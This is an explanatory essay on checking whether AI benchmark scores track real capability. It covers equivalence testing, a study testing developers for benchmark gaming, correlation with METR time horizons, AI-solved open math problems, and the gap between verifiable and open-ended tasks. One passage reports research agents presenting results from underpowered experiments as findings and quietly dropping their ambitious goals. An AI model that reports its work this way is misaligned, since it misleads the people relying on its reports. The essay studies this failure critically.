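### Why a non-significant gap doesn't prove agreement

A small study will often miss even a large gap between a benchmark and an external measure. To show that the two agree, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then show that the true gap is probably smaller. Statisticians call this equivalence testing.

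If the evaluator decides that a gap of less than 5 points in either direction is too small to matter, the conclusion depends on the whole confidence interval.

| Estimated gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −6 to 10 | Unclear |
| 2 points | 0 to 4 | The measures agree to within 5 points |
| 3 points | 2 to 4 | There is a gap, but it is too small to matter |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | The gap is larger than 5 points |

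An interval from −6 to 10 doesn't show whether the benchmark still tracks its target. It includes zero, so a paper might report "no significant difference", but it also includes a gap of 10 points, twice the 5-point limit the evaluator considers important. An interval from 0 to 4 has the same estimate, but every value in it is below that limit.

Narrowing the interval from 16 points to 4 takes about 16 times as much data. If a model succeeds about 75% of the time on both measures and the tasks are independent, that means going from about 225 tasks on each measure to about 3,600. Running 3,600 tasks is cheap for an automated benchmark but very expensive for an external measure that relies on experts.

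Choosing the margin requires judging what the score is for. With a margin of 20 points, nearly any benchmark would pass. An average can also hide large errors. If a benchmark overstates the performance of half the models by 10 points and understates the other half by 10, the average gap is zero, but the ranking may be badly wrong.

### The Rosetta Stone test for gaming

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of gaming in a large collection of published scores. They first put models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

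score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The gaming test compares how capable the models look on two groups of benchmarks.

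1. They labeled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight major AI developers had published its own model's score on it at least once.
2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the others in the "not-optimized-for" group tended to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with the ten not-optimized-for ones that had the most scores.
3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated the process with different anchors.
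4. They compared the result with the gaps that appeared when they split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor.

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits produced a gap this large about a fifth of the time. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

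#### How large a gap could the test miss?

The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for the gap, but the average p-value allows a rough estimate. If the errors are about normal, a gap of 0.12 units with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. To be statistically significant, the gap would have needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 0.3 units or more, which is larger than the spread of about 0.2 units among the ten best models in the study.

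Some features of the design also make gaming harder to find. A company can publish a score on a benchmark it never trained for, or train for a benchmark and publish nothing, so some benchmarks may be labeled wrongly. If a quarter of the benchmarks in each group had the wrong label, a true gap of 0.3 units would be measured as only about 0.15. Ho and colleagues also favored models that weren't heavily optimized for one benchmark, which makes sense for estimating general capability but leaves out some of the models most likely to show gaming.

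With this formula, the test can detect gaming only if some models benefit more than others. If optimization raised every model's apparent capability on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would lower D, just as it would for an easier benchmark, and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged.

The study found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their other scores predicted, and that several did worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different things. It could also mean that Claude models really are better at programming, which would make the high coding scores accurate.

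So the null result is some evidence against a very large advantage on the benchmarks that companies advertise, but not evidence that the advantage is zero. Two of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and is one of the eight developers whose conduct it examines.

#### When every benchmark has the same bias

Comparing two groups of benchmarks can't reveal a bias that both groups share. Suppose developers train models on huge numbers of short, clearly specified tasks, and this helps with tests of all kinds more than with real work. Models would then look equally capable on the benchmarks developers optimized for and on the others, and both groups would overstate how well the models do real work.

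Kearns argues that several flawed tests of mathematical reasoning can together give a good estimate by the law of large numbers. This works when their errors are independent. If 20 benchmarks have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. But if all 20 are 5 points too high for the same reason, so is the average. Kearns's statistical model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than existing methods. That is good evidence that the model captures something the tasks have in common, which could be ability, a shared bias or both.

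### Predicting results outside the benchmark

A stronger test is whether benchmark scores predict a separate measurement. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure how long people take on tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and checked it on the rest.

The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond, the science test, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. That is surprising because SWE-bench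 Verified and METR's tasks both involve software, but it may only reflect a small sample.

The overall result is based on roughly 26 models, about ten of which were in the check. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, and with ten models the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.98. Later models are also better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. The result would be more convincing if the estimates also predicted which of several models released in the same month had the longest time horizon. METR's tasks, although separate from the benchmarks, are also still test tasks.

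Expert ratings of finished work would be closer to the target, but estimating a correlation precisely requires many models, and experts would have to rate work from each one. With five models, the number in METR's maintainer study, an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.99. With 30 models, the interval would be about 0.8 to 0.95.

Experts' ratings can also fail to predict outcomes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes research in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. Validating a benchmark of research ability against the first ratings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the finished work.

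### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case where results have also improved outside benchmarks. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The 32 problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with internal Claude models.

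Open problems are useful as an external measure because a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program judge the result, so a model can't score by exploiting a benchmark's grader. Binder's ranking also depends on what mathematicians wrote about, which makes it harder to pick only the problems that AI solved. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results aren't mainly lucky finds of a single counterexample.

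Specialists have been impressed by how the proofs work, too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite technique of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considers about as different as possible. The reactions came from volunteers, who aren't a representative sample, but a specialist's account of a proof contains information that a score doesn't.

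These results refute the claim that AI systems have only become better at math tests, but they don't show how reliably the systems solve hard problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as an existence proof, which doesn't give a success rate unless someone also counts the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) does this for OpenAI's release of October 2026. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published papers on 372 of them. It lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems the model tried. That is extraordinary for research mathematics, but a person who relied on the model for a particular problem would usually not get a full solution.

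#### Why this doesn't validate any one test

Scores on nearly all math benchmarks rose in the years before these breakthroughs, including benchmarks whose questions had leaked. The breakthroughs therefore can't show which tests were measuring mathematical ability.

Many of the results also came from internal models, sometimes with a mathematician's guidance, whereas buyers see the scores of public models working alone. To validate a particular test, researchers would have to give several models with different scores the same open problems, computing budget and amount of human help. If the higher scorers solved more of the problems, the test would be tracking the ability to do research mathematics, though it might still be a poor guide to performance on other tasks, such as filling in a tax return.

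### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

Developers can train models on tasks that a program can check, such as proofs. Progress may be slower on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is improving quickly on verifiable tasks but believe there is a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks made of verifiable tasks could track verifiable work well and increasingly overstate progress on other work.

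Their main evidence comes from a study that all three helped to write. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

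The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented negative results as findings even though the experiments were too small to detect much. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

The study is good evidence that those agents failed at those two projects. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers' faults unmistakable. The study tested open-ended work at only one point in time, so it can't show that the gap is growing. Narayanan has acknowledged that agents might soon overcome the limitations.

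#### What data would test the claim

The first requirement is a series of models tested on both kinds of task. Even then, the answer can depend on the scale. Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable tasks | 40% | 70% | +30 | × 3.5 |
| Open-ended tasks | 10% | 28% | +18 | × 3.5 |

The gap grows from 30 points to 42, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) improve by the same factor on both the verifiable and the open-ended tasks. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a single rise in general capability would produce this pattern if the open-ended tasks had always been harder by a fixed amount. The gap in points would later shrink as scores on the verifiable tasks approached 100%. Kapoor and colleagues would need to say whether they mean a gap in points or in odds, and a result that held on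 both scales would be much more convincing.

The tasks also have to be equally long. According to the survey of research agents, agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and did worse when it was long. Comparing one-hour coding problems with six-day research projects could therefore confound the effect of length with the effect of open-endedness. A fair comparison would include long verifiable tasks and short open-ended ones.

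Finally, the graders should also review human work, without knowing whether a human or a model produced each piece, as in METR's maintainer study. Kirgis and colleagues note that when a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the gap between successive models and human researchers shrank equally fast on both kinds of task, with length held constant, the claim of a growing chasm would be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which could supply part of this evidence.

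### When the test setup hides a model's ability

A model may also fail because of how researchers ran the test. A score records what the model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. A model that lacks a calculator or runs out of time may fail at something it could otherwise do, and its score then understates its ability. Rigid scoring that rejects correct answers has the same effect.

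Computing time can matter just as much. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's mathematical results averaged about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. But one of the most important, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far longer. A benchmark that stopped every model after three hours would probably have recorded a failure on that problem.

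A benchmark and an external measure can give different results because the model was set up differently for each. Suppose a company runs its model on a coding benchmark with carefully tuned software and reports 80%. Researchers then test the model on comparable real jobs with a basic agent, and it succeeds on 60%. If it would have succeeded on 77% with the company's software, the setup accounts for 17 of the 20 points. A customer who only has the basic agent still sees the full gap, so the right comparison depends on whether the target is the model's potential or the product as people use it.

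To see whether a poor setup explains a failure, researchers can improve the setup until further changes stop helping. They should choose the prompts and tools on practice tasks and report the score on others, to avoid the winner's curse. Kirgis and colleagues ran a simpler check by repeating one of their two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's agent software for its own models. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original software is unlikely to be the main cause. But both original runs had ended with less than half of the budget for model use spent, and the study doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had been made to keep working.
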